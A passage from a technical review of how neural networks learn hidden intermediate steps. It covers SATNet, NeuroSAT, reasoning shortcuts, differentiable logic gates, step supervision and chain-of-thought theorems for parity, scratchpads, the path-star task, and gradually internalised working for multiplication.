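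The image network gets no useful corrections until SATNet has learned some of the rules, and SATNet can't learn the rules while the digits it receives are meaningless.

Topan and colleagues avoided this circularity by starting with the pictures alone. They used a separate network to sort the pictures into nine groups by appearance, then trained the image network to reproduce these groups. The system could then separate 3s from 7s, but its groups had not yet been matched to digits. To match them, the researchers compared where SATNet put each group among the empty cells with where each digit appeared in the solution. The loss favored matches between each group and any digit.

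After this stage, only 22.3% of cells were right, compared with about 11% by chance, but that was enough to identify the groups. With ordinary training, the system then solved 64.8% of whole puzzles, almost as many as with the leaked labels. The method needs at least about 88% of the pictures to be in the right group, and 4 of 10 grouping runs fell below that. Sudoku leaves little room for misread digits. When Topan and colleagues changed a single given digit in puzzles made of symbols, the share that SATNet solved fell from 96.6% to 3.2% at best.

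This method recovers a hidden step without labels for it, but it relies on knowing that there are nine symbols and that pictures of the same symbol look alike. It can't be used the same way for the carries in a multiplication, because they have no pictures to sort.

### A search procedure learned from single bits

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, built a network called NeuroSAT that contains no relaxed solver. It treats a SAT problem as a graph with a node for every clause and every literal (a variable or its negation), and each node has a vector of 128 numbers. In each round, the network updates each clause's vector using the vectors of its literals, then updates each literal's vector using the vectors of the clauses that contain it and of its negation. After 26 rounds, the network converts each literal's vector into a score and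 averages the scores to predict whether the problem has a solution.

Selsam and colleagues trained the model only on that prediction. To generate a problem, they added random clauses until it had no solution, then made a second version by negating or un-negating one variable in the last clause, which made it solvable again. The two versions of a 40-variable problem differ in one place out of about a thousand, so counting clauses, the kind of shortcut BERT used in SimpleLogic, doesn't help tell them apart.

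After training on millions of problems, NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new 40-variable problems as solvable or unsolvable. It recognised 96% of the unsolvable problems and 73% of the solvable ones. On solvable problems, it typically guessed "unsolvable" with low confidence for many rounds, then switched abruptly to "solvable" with high confidence. By then the vectors had separated into two groups. Setting one group to true and the other to false gave a correct solution to 70% of all solvable problems, nearly as many as the network had recognised.

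So a single bit per problem was enough for gradient descent to find a search procedure, with the solution as a hidden intermediate step. The same network also solves much larger problems than those it was trained on if it runs for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The graph probably helped a lot, since it encodes which variables interact and makes every node follow the same rules. An LSTM that received the clauses without this structure did no better than chance even on its training problems. Selsam and colleagues also included problems with as few as 10 variables in the training data to speed up learning.

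NeuroSAT performs much worse than conventional SAT solvers. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) describes a later design that proposes values for the variables at every step, scores them with a loss that needs no labels, and uses the result in the next step. Scoring proposed values can reward partial progress, unlike a single yes-or-no answer. The design did better than the neural network it was compared with on every type of problem tested.

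### Wrong steps that give right answers

In many neuro-symbolic systems, people write the rules, and a network only has to learn to recognise the symbols, which the literature calls concepts. Marconato and colleagues review a problem they call a reasoning shortcut, in which the network learns the wrong concepts but still gets every answer right. This can happen even when the rules are correct and the data contain no errors.

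Suppose a network sees pairs of handwritten digits, its built-in rule is addition, and the only target is the sum. One data set in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) includes just four combinations of even digits:

| Digits in the pictures | Target | A wrong reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 1 + 5 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 3 + 7 |
| 4 and 6 | 10 | 5 + 5 |
| 4 and 8 | 12 | 5 + 7 |

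The wrong reading takes every 0 for a 1, every 2 for a 3, every 4 and 6 for a 5, and every 8 for a 7, and all four sums still come out right. In general, if the network reads a 6 as r, it must read 0 as 6 − r, 4 as 10 − r, 8 as 2 + r and 2 as 8 − r to satisfy the sums. Any r from 1 to 6 keeps all five values between 0 and 9, so there are six possible readings, not seven as the paper states, and only r = 6 is correct. Training the network to recognize a 4 would be enough to determine all five digits.

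All six readings would still have zero loss with exact logic and a perfect optimiser, so neither the relaxation nor the gradient causes the problem. More pictures of the same four combinations wouldn't help, though other combinations might. With parity, by contrast, the answers determine the hidden subset, but the gradient doesn't show which subset it is.

A reasoning shortcut does no harm until someone reuses the concepts. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly. Suppose engineers then add a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. In an emergency, the car would drive on even with a pedestrian in front of it, because the network reports the pedestrian as a red light.

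*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) studies a smaller digit task in which three readings satisfy all four training rules but only one is right. Marconato and colleagues consider preventing such shortcuts without many labels an open problem.

### Machines that run soft programs

Some neural networks are meant to learn a whole program from examples of its inputs and outputs. The Neural Turing Machine gives a network a separate memory that it can read and write. The Neural GPU repeatedly applies the same small operation to a grid of numbers.

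An ordinary computer reads one memory cell at a time, and choosing a cell is a discrete step. A differentiable machine instead gives every cell a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and reads the weighted average. Writing works in the same way. If a is the weight of a cell, then

new content = (1 − a) · old content + a · new value.

*Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a machine that also relaxes its instructions and its position in the program from discrete choices into weighted mixtures. It executes every instruction at every step, each in proportion to its weight. If all the weights are 0 or 1, it behaves like a normal computer. With weights in between, the relaxation fails, and the failure gets worse with every step. If the correct instruction has a weight of 0.9 at every step, the correct program contributes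 only 35% of the result after 10 steps (0.9^10) and 0.6% after 48.

Long programs also cause trouble for the gradient, whether or not they involve any relaxation. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain why. Let s_t be the state of the system after t steps, produced from the previous state by s_t = f(s_(t−1), θ), where θ stands for the weights. By the chain rule, the effect that θ has at step k reaches the final state through the product

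(∂s_t/∂s_(t−1)) · (∂s_(t−1)/∂s_(t−2)) · … · (∂s_(k+1)/∂s_k).

If the state is a single number and every factor is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, so early steps have almost no influence on training. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 14,000. If the state has many numbers, the factors are matrices, and their product can grow in some directions while shrinking in others.

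A huge gradient can be mathematically correct and still be useless. Metz and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

0.1·sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1,

which is a wide bowl with small ripples. The ripples are never more than 0.1 high, so they hardly matter for finding the bottom. But their slope can be as large as 0.1·w/π. For w = 100 that is about 3.2, while the slope of the bowl is only 0.2 at x = 10. The gradient therefore points down the nearest ripple and says almost nothing about the bowl.

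In a simulated walking robot, the loss became rougher as the number of simulated steps grew. Averaging the loss over random variations made it smooth again, but the variance of the gradients still increased exponentially with the number of steps. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise too slowly to offset this growth. With a trained optimiser (a small network that updates the weights of another network), the variance exploded at some settings but grew only modestly at others, so a long loop doesn't always make the gradient unusable. When it does, comparing the loss at slightly different weights can give a better estimate of the smoothed loss's slope than averaging exact gradients, although this becomes inefficient with many weights.

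Saldyt and Kambhampati describe Neural Turing Machines as exceptionally hard to train, even compared with other networks that work step by step. They therefore compiled known algorithms directly into their machine instead of using gradient descent to find the program. They trained a network only to choose an algorithm and supply the inputs.

In one experiment, a small network had to pass two numbers to a program that computes a Fibonacci-like sequence. The gradient had to travel back through every step of the program:

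| Program steps | Accuracy, numbers below 128 | Accuracy, numbers below 256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 85.8% | 95.6% |
| 16 | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| 24 | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 32 | 46.4% | 89.4% |
| 40 | 99.8% | 100% |
| 48 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy didn't fall with length, although they had expected it to. The larger range of numbers also provided more training data, which seems to have helped with whatever went wrong at 32 steps. This fits the analysis by Metz and colleagues, in which both the size and the number of the factors matter.

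Sorting letters was much harder. Llama 3.2, with about a billion parameters and a correct sorting program built in, sorted only 37% of 8-letter strings and 33% of 12-letter ones. Saldyt and Kambhampati mainly blame the difficulty of extracting single letters from tokens that may contain several. They also say that the program, which often runs for hundreds of instructions, amplifies numerical errors. They didn't test the model on strings already split into letters, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

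Saldyt and Kambhampati's arithmetic experiments come closer to isolating the gradient's effect. A network learned to use a multiplication or addition table almost immediately, but had more trouble learning to use a circuit of soft gates that performs the same arithmetic. The gradient's path through the circuit is much longer, and the circuit also needs its numbers in binary. They suggest training with the table and then replacing it with a circuit or an ordinary calculator, which takes the same inputs and has no limit on the size of the numbers.

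### Networks of soft logic gates

Logic gate networks relax the smallest operations, individual logic gates. Each node has two inputs, chosen at random and fixed, and training determines which gate the node becomes. Two inputs have four possible patterns, and a gate can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible gates. They include AND, OR, XOR, their negations, and gates that pass on one input.

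In the version that Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, build on, a node computes all 16 soft gates and mixes them:

f(a, b) = w1·g1(a, b) + w2·g2(a, b) + … + w16·g16(a, b).

The weights w are positive and add up to one. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight, which leaves a plain digital circuit that runs extremely fast. Petersen and colleagues reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 61 million gates.

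Training deep networks of this kind is difficult because the gradients cancel. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, trace this to the fact that every gate comes with its negation. Soft "and" is a·b, and its slope with respect to a is b. Its negation is 1 − a·b, with slope −b. If the two have weights of 0.07 and 0.06, together they contribute

0.07·b − 0.06·b = 0.01·b.

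The other seven pairs cancel in the same way, so the node outputs 0.5 for any inputs if all 16 weights are equal.

Petersen and colleagues found that, with random starting weights, each gate shrinks the gradient to between 0.1 and 0.2 times its size. After six layers, the gradient is between a millionth and about 60 millionths of its original size, which is consistent with earlier networks of this type working well only up to six layers. Rüttgers and colleagues measured a gradient of about 10^−34 after 40 layers, or a factor of 0.14 per layer. Petersen and colleagues got past six layers by starting every node as a gate that mostly passes on its first input.

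The gradient fails here because the design of the node destroys a signal that might have been useful, so a better design can restore it. Redesigning the node would not help if the target were a random parity, because the variance theorem applies to soft gates too. The experiments with these gates mostly test image recognition, so they don't show whether such a network could find a long chain of exact steps.

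### From soft gates to hard ones

The relaxation produces a soft network, which can lose accuracy when it is converted to a hard circuit after training. This loss is called the discretisation gap. Petersen and colleagues describe it as minimal. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that it was small on simple images such as handwritten digits but about 3% on CIFAR-10, and that it grew as networks got deeper.

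In their 12-layer network, 49.81% of the nodes had not converged to a single logic gate by the end of training. Converting such a node to a hard gate replaces a broad mixture of gates with just one of them. Most of these nodes were in the early layers, as would be expected if the gradient shrank on its way back through the network. So vanishing gradients probably caused at least part of the gap.

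Yousefi and colleagues changed training so that each node always uses a single hard gate. At every step, they add random noise to the 16 scores that determine the weights, and the node uses the gate with the highest resulting score. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which makes the chance of picking a gate equal to its weight. A hard choice has no slope, so they calculate the gradient as if the node had used a soft mixture with the same noise.

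Training reached the best accuracy of the original method's hard circuits 4.5 times faster. The gap shrank by 98%, and no gates remained undecided. Noise alone reduced the gap, and using hard gates during training reduced it further but slightly slowed progress. Yousefi and colleagues also show mathematically that the noise acts approximately like a penalty on sharp curvature, so training favours weights for which small changes, such as rounding, do little damage. They tested the method mainly on CIFAR-10, where these networks reached about 57% accuracy, which is not especially high.

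Rüttgers and colleagues changed the node itself. They point out that the gate with the largest weight isn't always the one that the mixture most resembles. Take a node with a weight of 0.4 on "a", 0.3 on "b" and 0.3 on "a or b":

| a, b | Mixture | "a" | "a or b" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture is closest to "a or b", but the usual rule would convert the node to "a". Their version drops the 16 weights and learns the four outputs in the truth table directly:

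f(a, b) = (1−a)(1−b)·w00 + (1−a)b·w01 + a(1−b)·w10 + ab·w11.

Each w lies between 0 and 1 and is rounded to the nearer of the two at the end, which always gives the closest gate. The four outputs are independent, so no gate competes with its own negation within a node. On CIFAR-10, training needed 8.5 times fewer steps. The reduction in parameters also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A gate with four inputs needs 16 parameters, compared with 65,536 under the old method.

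The new nodes still don't guarantee a usable gradient. With unsuitable starting weights, the gradient was multiplied by about 0.4 at each layer and fell to about 10^−16 after 40 layers. A node usually feeds several others, and if those nodes are equally likely to be a gate or its negation, the gradients they send back tend to cancel when added. Rüttgers and colleagues found that deep networks also need starting weights that favour some gates over their negations.

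## Supervising the intermediate steps

If the gradient carries no information about a hidden step, the most direct remedy is to make that step a training target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed with the sloping lines that this strengthens the gradient signal, but did not prove that training then succeeds. Wies and colleagues proved that it does.

Their main example is the parity of an unknown half of d bits. The steps multiply the relevant bits in pairs, then multiply those products in pairs, and so on until one is left. A simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a list of numbers as it goes, has to output every product in turn. It is trained with teacher forcing, which means it receives the correct earlier products as input, even where its own would have been wrong.

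Suppose d is 64, so 32 bits are relevant. If the final answer is the only target, training has to find the right one of about 1.8 × 10^18 subsets. When the steps are targets, it has to find the right pair of earlier tokens for each of 31 products. There are fewer than 100,000 candidate pairs across all the steps, and the right pair predicts its product perfectly.

The theorem has two halves. With step supervision, the network reaches any error ε above zero after a number of updates that grows only polynomially with d and 1/ε. With the answer as the only target, the error stays within ε of random guessing for nearly every subset, unless the number of updates is exponential in d. (The second half assumes slightly imprecise gradients averaged over all the data, so it doesn't cover the specially built network of Abbe and Sandon.)

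In the first half, the number of updates is roughly

((φ + log(1/δ)) / ε)²,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and φ measures how complex the steps are. φ grows polynomially with the number of steps but exponentially with the number of tokens that a single step depends on. Each product depends on two tokens, and φ is then proportional to d. The parity computed in one go depends on d/2 tokens.

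After training, the network builds on its own uncorrected intermediate results, so one mistake can make every later step wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the steps' error rates under teacher forcing. If each of 31 steps is wrong 0.1% of the time under teacher forcing, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

They also tested transformers the size of BERT. Without supervision on the intermediate steps, a network of this size showed no sign of learning to compute the parity of 32 input bits after more than 2 million training steps, but the same network learned the task easily when the intermediate steps were supervised.

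The result extends beyond parity to any computation that takes polynomial time. Such a computation can be written as a circuit of simple gates. If every gate's output is a target, each step depends on only a few earlier values, so a network can learn the whole computation from labelled steps. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these computations are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn from answers alone.

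But someone has to label the steps, and in the parity task, labelling even the first product requires knowing which bits belong to the subset, which is all the model has to learn. Step supervision is useful when the steps are available from another source, such as written worked solutions. Wies and colleagues needed a number of labelled steps proportional to d, and they leave open whether a fixed number could give a similar advantage.

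### One update with the steps, none without

In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended this to a one-layer transformer that writes out the products. Its weights only determine how much each step attends to each earlier position. A fixed function then turns the average of two signs into their product, mapping an average of 0 (the signs differ) to −1 and an average of 1 or −1 (the signs agree) to +1.

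At the start, every step attends equally to all m earlier tokens. For a step with the correct value y, the useful part of the gradient for the attention on token x_j is proportional to

(1/m²) · sum over all earlier tokens x_i of the average of y·x_j·x_i.

If y is the product of x_1 and x_2, then y·x_1·x_2 is always 1, while every other combination averages out to about zero. The gradient toward the two correct tokens is therefore about 1/m², where m is the number of earlier tokens, and the gradient toward the rest is almost zero. With 64 earlier tokens, 1/m² is about 0.00024, which is small but easy to detect with enough data. Kim and Suzuki prove that slightly more than d² examples are enough, up to a constant factor, and that a single very large gradient step then moves almost all the attention to the correct pair at every product at once.

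A single update is enough only because multiplication is built into the network and the learning rate is much larger than usual. More importantly, each intermediate step has its own gradient signal, which shrinks only like 1/d².

For training on answers alone, they prove that any method using slightly wrong gradients cannot succeed within a certain polynomial number of steps, even when the gradients come from a finite data set. If the data set is exponentially large, no polynomial number of steps is enough. The guarantee is quite weak for smaller data sets. With about d^15 examples, it rules out success only within roughly d steps. The proof also lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradient, whereas ordinary rounding or sampling noise isn't chosen to prevent learning.

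The experiments show a wider gap than the theorem guarantees. Kim and Suzuki trained models on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, with 8, 16 or 32 relevant bits and ordinary small learning rates. With 32 relevant bits, the model trained on answers alone stopped improving almost immediately, and adding layers didn't help. The model trained with teacher forcing solved the task.

Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, find a similar contrast in their upper limit on the error on new examples. The limit grows linearly with the number of bits when the model writes out the steps, and exponentially when it doesn't. They assume an idealised learner that finds solutions with small weights and a flat loss around them, so the result doesn't show whether gradient descent would find such solutions. The exponential limit also doesn't prove that the actual error grows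 exponentially.

### Learning from its own steps

A model trained only with teacher forcing has only ever continued from correct steps, so it may cope badly with its own mistakes. Kim and Suzuki note that practitioners often feed in correct steps only some of the time and otherwise let the model continue from its own.

They also tried training without teacher forcing. The transformer generated the whole chain itself, and the loss compared every step with its correct value. This reduced the error on the steps but left accuracy on the final answer at chance. Until the first products are right, the later ones are computed from incorrect values, and their gradients overwhelm the useful ones.

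Kim and Suzuki solve this with a check that blocks later steps until the earlier ones work. An untrained step averages so many signs that the result is always close to 0, which the fixed function turns into −1. To detect this, they run the model on extra unlabeled random bit strings. If a step's output is close to −1 on all of them, it carries no information, and the model sets every later step that uses it to zero. Training then proceeds one level of the tree at a time, starting with the products of two bits and then the products of four.

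They prove that with this check and some other changes, such as rounding the weights to whole numbers after every update, the model learns a parity of k bits in log2(k) updates, or five updates for 32 bits. In the corresponding experiment, the loss fell in visible stages. The method is a form of self-checking. It still needs the correct value of every step as a target, but it doesn't need the correct steps as input.

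### Scratchpads

A scratchpad is the text in which a model writes its intermediate steps before the answer. Whether it helps depends on how training uses it. Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad agnostic if the model can write anything there and training sets no targets for it. As described earlier, they prove that an agnostic scratchpad doesn't make a variant of the cycle task learnable. In an educated scratchpad, a person who knows something about the task designs the steps, and training uses them as targets.

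To measure how much an educated scratchpad helps, they extend the globality degree to sequences. It becomes the smallest k such that every written step can be predicted at least slightly better than chance from some k tokens, which may come from the input or from earlier steps. (The learner also gets the token counts, as before.)

For the parity of k bits, the scratchpad contains the running products. Each product depends on only two tokens, so the degree falls from k to 2.

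For the cycle task, the scratchpad follows the arrows from one of the two named nodes. Take the six arrows

a→x, n→y, q→a, t→n, y→t, x→q

and the question whether a is connected to t. The scratchpad reads a, x, q, a, and then the answer 0, because the path has returned to its start without meeting t. To write the next node, the model has to find the arrow that leaves the current one. Suppose it looks at only three tokens: the current node and the two ends of the first arrow in the list. With 24 arrows, there is a 1 in 24 chance that this arrow leaves the current node, and then its other end is the correct next step. That is enough of a signal for the definition, so the degree falls from at least n to 3. Transformers trained with this scratchpad learned the task easily even as the rings grew.

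In principle, a scratchpad could break up any polynomial-time computation like this. Abbe and colleagues point out that someone who knows the target completely doesn't need to learn it, but may still want a network to learn it to develop useful representations.

### From short chains to long ones

Even with a well-designed scratchpad, a model can fail on problems that need more steps than those it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on graphs with 24 nodes in which the path to follow was always 6 steps long. It quickly reached perfect accuracy, but failed on graphs of the same size with paths of 12 steps. It had practised each kind of step thousands of times, but it had also learned how long the scratchpad should be.

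Their remedy is the inductive scratchpad. It is for tasks that repeat one operation g on a changing state s:

s[i] = g(question, s[i−1]).

When the model writes a new state, it can attend only to the question and the previous state. The positions are also renumbered so that every state appears to be the first. The model therefore has no information about how many steps it has taken, and it has to learn g. With this change, the transformer trained on 6 steps could also follow the longer paths.

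The same idea works for arithmetic. A model trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, depending on the random starting weights. For addition, one version put random spaces between the digits and went from 10 digits in training to 18 in testing. Another, which shifts the numbers along as it adds them and needs a less natural input format, went from 4 digits to 26. Abbe and colleagues list earlier methods that went, for example, from 10 digits to 12, 5 to 15 or 40 to 65, though with different models and formats. Besides the steps themselves, the designer of an inductive scratchpad has to know that they are all the same operation and what information has to pass from one to the next.

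The task also affects how far a learned chain extends. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) study tasks in which a series of actions changes a state, and the model writes down the state after each action. They prove that gradient descent teaches a one-layer transformer to do this from short examples.

In one group of tasks, such as turning the hand of a clock with six positions, exactly one action leads from any given state to any other. A model trained on short chains of these actions can solve much longer ones, up to a length of d^c, where d is the maximum length in the setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. In the other group, many actions can lead from one state to another. An example is a shell game in which the state is the position of a ball under one of five cups and each action rearranges the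 cups. Of the 120 possible rearrangements, 24 move the ball from the first cup to the third. Because so many actions have the same effect, the model's attention focuses less sharply on the right one, and the model can handle chains only a constant factor longer than those in training.

Huang and colleagues show that the model can get past this limit by training on its own solutions. It solves problems somewhat longer than those it has seen, trains on those solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long. Going from chains of 4 actions to chains of 128 takes five doublings. People have to provide the steps only for short problems, which considerably reduces the work of step supervision.

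Computer scientists believe that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the arrangement of five or more cups in shell games of every length without writing anything down. The written steps therefore make this task possible to compute as well as possible to learn. By contrast, a four-layer transformer can compute parity directly.

### When the steps come after the answer

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which training shows the model every step of the solution and the model still fails. A path-star graph has a central node from which several arms extend. The input lists the arrows in random order and names the centre and the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path between them. For example, the arms might be

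4→8→2→7, 4→5→10→6 and 4→9→1→3,

with the question "from 4 to 7". The answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

Only the 8 is difficult to predict. Teacher forcing gives the model the correct path so far, so after the 8 it just has to find the arrow that starts at 8, and then the one that starts at 2. To choose the 8, it has to work out which arm leads to 7, and the path so far doesn't help with that.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 examples: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. When the graph had d arms, all three found the right path about 1/d of the time, as if they picked an arm at random. When given a wrong first node, they nearly always followed that arm to its end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. They argue that the model learns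 the easy nodes first and then learns nothing more from them about the path as a whole. The only remaining supervision is on the first node, and predicting it requires working out the whole chain at once.

Two changes to the training support this explanation. The first has the model write the path backwards, from 7 to 4, so that each node follows from the one before. Even models trained from scratch solved this version. The second hides the correct path from the model during training and makes it predict all the nodes at once. This usually made the task too hard to fit, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

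Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, questioned how much of the failure is due to teacher forcing. When a small transformer had to predict only the first node, with no easy nodes to distract it, it failed just as completely. (Bachmann and Nagarajan ran this test too, and take the view that the easy nodes do their harm by using up supervision, not by getting in the way.) Frydenlund then kept teacher forcing and changed how the graph was written. The table gives the share of 11 runs that learned the task:

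| Arrows in the input | Question | Path written | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled | After the graph | Forwards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled | After the graph | Backwards | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | Forwards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Each arm in order | After the graph | Forwards | 100% | 36% | 9% | 9% |
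| Each arm in order | Before the graph | Forwards | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

So teacher forcing doesn't make the task unlearnable. When each arm is written in order, the model no longer needs the hidden chain of steps that assembles the arms from scattered arrows. Frydenlund also trained on the same graph several times with different goals. This raised the success rate for four arms from 9% to 91% when each arm was in order and the question came after the graph, but the rate stayed at zero when the arrows were shuffled. Frydenlund also found some settings in which a transformer that could use later positions as well as earlier ones solved the task consistently.

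The first node alone is as hard to learn as the first node followed by the rest, so the later nodes don't seem to make learning harder. They don't help either, because they come after the decision that depends on them. Bachmann and Nagarajan make a similar point when they reconcile their result with the theorem of Wies and colleagues, arguing that the model needs the reversed path before it writes the first node. Whoever supplies the steps must therefore also order them so that each follows easily from those before it.

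### Hints for classical algorithms

Researchers who train networks to imitate textbook algorithms call the intermediate steps "hints". The standard test is *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), which covers 30 algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. The hints record the algorithm's variables at every step. For quicksort, they include the left and right pointers (*Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, 2023). For bubble sort, they give the current order of the items and the two that the algorithm compares next.

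The evidence is mixed on whether hints, a form of step supervision, improve learning. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) cites several studies in which they did not necessarily help, and other work that found them effective when used correctly.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, got competitive results without hints. They noticed that earlier comparisons had been unfair because a model with hints predicts them at each step and feeds the predictions into the next step, while the usual model without hints lacks this stage of computation. They kept the stage but set no targets for it, which noticeably improved the results. For some tasks, they also trained the network to form similar internal vectors for inputs that an algorithm would process identically, such as two lists whose items are in the same relative order. On sorting, their model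 scored 98.7%, compared with 95.2% for the best earlier one.

They also compared models trained on insertion sort with and without hints. The model with hints updated its answer gradually, in roughly the order in which the algorithm moves the items. The model without hints had almost its entire answer after the first few steps, because it worked on all the items in parallel. In the model with hints, the predicted steps often disagreed with the final output, so the network may have learned the steps and the answer as two separate tasks. The extra loss on the chained facts had a similar weakness.

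These results don't conflict with the theorems on parity. In the benchmark, the target for sorting is the item that comes immediately before each item in the sorted list. These are many separate targets, and the network can get each one right by comparing an item directly with the others. The task doesn't require a long chain of hidden steps, so making the network follow one can only slow it down. The second technique also uses human knowledge, since somebody has to know that only the relative order matters, but it requires less than a full record of the algorithm. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova count this as an advantage, because people have to design hints separately for each algorithm, and hints that suit one type of network may not suit another.

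### Which steps to show

Most tasks can be divided into steps in many ways, and some divisions don't make the task easier to learn. If the first step only copies the question, the second is as hard as the original task. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, prove that, for a learner that handles each step separately, a task with a fixed number of steps is as hard to learn as its hardest step. Their theorem is about learning from worked examples in a prompt, without changing the model's weights. In their tests on existing language models, accuracy on arithmetic tasks rose as the hardest step became easier, regardless of how complex the whole task was.

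Correct steps can still be hard to learn from if they come from sources that use different methods. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) considers data in which every answer and step is correct, and assumes that each method is easy to learn by itself. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it proves that a mixture of just two methods can be impossible to learn from efficiently, even if each example is labelled with its source.

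The proof uses intermediate steps that add no information to the final answer. Suppose one teacher decides a question by checking several conditions and answers "yes" if any of them holds. When the answer is "no", every condition must have failed, so every written step is "no" and can be filled in from the answer alone. A second teacher checks different conditions and answers "yes" only if all of them hold, so when the answer is "yes", every step is "yes". If the first teacher contributes only questions with the answer "no" and the second only questions with the answer "yes", the learner gets no more information than in end-to-end training, even though it has a complete and correct solution to every problem.

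In a second result, each source contributes at random and the examples aren't labelled by source. The proof requires a number of sources that grows slowly with the size of the problem. Such data can be too hard to learn from in polynomial time, however many examples there are, whereas a modest set of examples from a single source would be enough.

These are worst-case results, which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge often don't reflect how hard learning is in practice. Language models do learn from mixed data, but the theorems are consistent with the effort developers put into making solutions uniform. The solutions in NuminaMath-CoT, a large collection, came from school exercises, olympiads and online forums, and were all rewritten in the same format.

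Joshi and colleagues also describe a way to use several sources safely. The learner starts with many questions and answers but no steps. In each round, it chooses a small batch of questions and receives the steps for all of them from one source, though the source can change between rounds. It learns a predictor from each batch and combines the predictors at the end. The number of worked solutions per round doesn't depend on the required accuracy, and the number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the permitted error shrinks. Most of the data can consist of answers alone, but people or other models still have to write the steps for every batch.

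## Keeping the steps inside the network: internalised, latent and looped reasoning

A network trained on written steps normally has to write them out for every new question, which is slow when the working is long. The network would answer faster if it could learn from written steps and then carry them out internally. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes an early way to do this. One network, the teacher, learns to write out the steps (a chain of thought). Another learns to predict the teacher's internal vectors from the question alone, and these vectors replace the written steps. With this method GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, reached 97% accuracy on four-digit multiplication but only 10% on five-digit.

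*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) describes a simpler method that needs no teacher. A network is first trained to write out all the working, which is then deleted from the front, a little at a time, as training continues. The small multiplication network that Bai and colleagues analysed learned this way.

### Working that shrinks

Take 12 × 34. The working is 12 × 4 = 48 plus 12 × 30 = 360, and the answer is 408. Every number is written backwards, units first, so 48 becomes 8 4, 360 becomes 0 6 3 and 408 becomes 8 0 4. The same training example then goes through seven stages:

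| Stage | Working the network has to write | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | none | 8 0 4 |

If x is the question, z1 to zm are the tokens of the working and y is the answer, the loss after the removal of s tokens is

loss = −log P(z(s+1), …, zm, y | x).

Each stage removes one more written token, so the network must compute internally whatever information from that token is needed to predict the later ones. The remaining tokens are still targets and still supply a gradient, so the network never has to discover the whole chain at once.

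Longer problems have far more working. A product of two seven-digit numbers needs 148 tokens, so removing eight per pass through the data takes about 19 passes. Each removal also changes the loss abruptly, which made training unstable. To counter this, Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser after every removal, because it scales its updates using past gradients that no longer apply. They also removed a few extra tokens about 2% of the time, to make the move to the next stage less abrupt. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy fell when they left out either measure, removed the working from the end, or removed it twice as fast.

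Here are the results for GPT-2 Small:

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Working removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Working written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

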